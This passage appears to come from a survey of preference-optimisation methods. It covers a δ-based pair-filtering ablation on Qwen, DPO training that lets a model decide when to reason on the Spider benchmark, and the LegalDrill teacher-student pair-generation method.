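In the ablation on filtering pairs for the Qwen model, training on the lower half of the δ range gave an average of 34.96, compared with 34.04 for the upper half and 34.65 for all pairs. These differences are too small to support a strong conclusion about which filter works best. They also do not contradict the recipes that pair the best answer with the worst, because δ measures how far a hint shifts the model rather than how much better the hinted answer is.

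Jang and colleagues used DPO to train a model to choose when to reason. For each database question, they sampled 16 answers with reasoning and 16 without. If all the direct answers were correct, they used a direct answer as the chosen one, even when the reasoned answers were also correct. Otherwise, the chosen answer usually came from the mode with more correct answers, and the rejected answer was an incorrect one from the other mode. The pairs therefore taught the model to skip unnecessary reasoning as well as to answer correctly. They argue for this kind of routing, but not for DPO over the reinforcement learning methods that earlier work had used for it.

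| Accuracy on the Spider benchmark (%) | One greedy answer | Vote over eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses when to reason, SFT | 85.3 | 86.7 |
| Chooses when to reason, SFT and DPO | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| Always reasons, SFT | 84.6 | 87.1 |
| Always reasons, SFT and DPO | 69.1 | 83.3 |

DPO slightly improved the model that chooses when to reason and shortened its average output from 187 to 176 tokens. For the model that always reasons, DPO cut greedy accuracy by more than 15 points. Accuracy when voting over eight sampled answers fell by less than four points, so the model could still often find the right query, but its most probable output had become much worse. Squeezing or likelihood displacement could produce this pattern, although accuracy scores alone are not enough to identify the cause.

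Fresh pairs can come from a model other than the one being trained. In *LegalDrill* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger teacher model writes pairs for a small legal model, the student. In each round, an auditing model looks for errors in the student's latest answers and turns them into general instructions, such as to ignore a time limit. The teacher follows one of these instructions to write a flawed answer, then writes a corrected version. Training uses only pairs whose difficulty score, based on the student's own judgement, is above a set threshold. For example, if the student gives the flawed answer a 70% chance of being correct and the corrected one 40%, the score is 0.3.

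Li and colleagues chose this approach because small models learn poorly from the long, exploratory traces of large ones. With Qwen3-30B as the teacher, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on questions about consumer contracts rose from 79% to 96%. That gain came from supervised fine-tuning and DPO together, so it does not show how much the preference pairs contributed.
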